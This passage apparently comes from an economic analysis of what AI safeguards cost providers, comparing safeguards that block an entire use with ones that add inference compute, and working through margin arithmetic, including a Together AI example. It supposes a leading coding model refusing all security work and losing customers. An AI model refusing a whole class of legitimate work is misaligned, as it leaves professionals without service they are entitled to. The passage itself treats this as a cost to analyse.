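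A safeguard that blocks a whole use should be analyzed separately from one that raises costs by a percentage. Suppose the leading coding model refuses all security work, and its developer loses customers who brought in 6% of revenue. The developer loses 6% of its gross profit. At an 85% margin, a safeguard applied to every customer would have to increase inference compute by 34% to reduce gross profit by the same share. At the reseller's 5% margin, a 0.3% increase would be enough. Sellers with wide margins should therefore worry more about losing customers, and sellers with thin margins about compute. A low average refusal rate combined with angry complaints from one profession suggests that the safeguard has blocked a whole use.

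Finally, a product that can't pay for a safeguard may belong to a company that can. Together AI gets only about 30 to 40% of its revenue from selling access to models, and most of the rest from renting out chips. Suppose model access brings in 35% of revenue and has a gross margin of only 5%. The safeguard would take 95% of the gross profit from model access but less than 4% of the whole company's. The company could therefore pay for the safeguard if its leaders wanted to, even though it would look unaffordable from the product's accounts alone.
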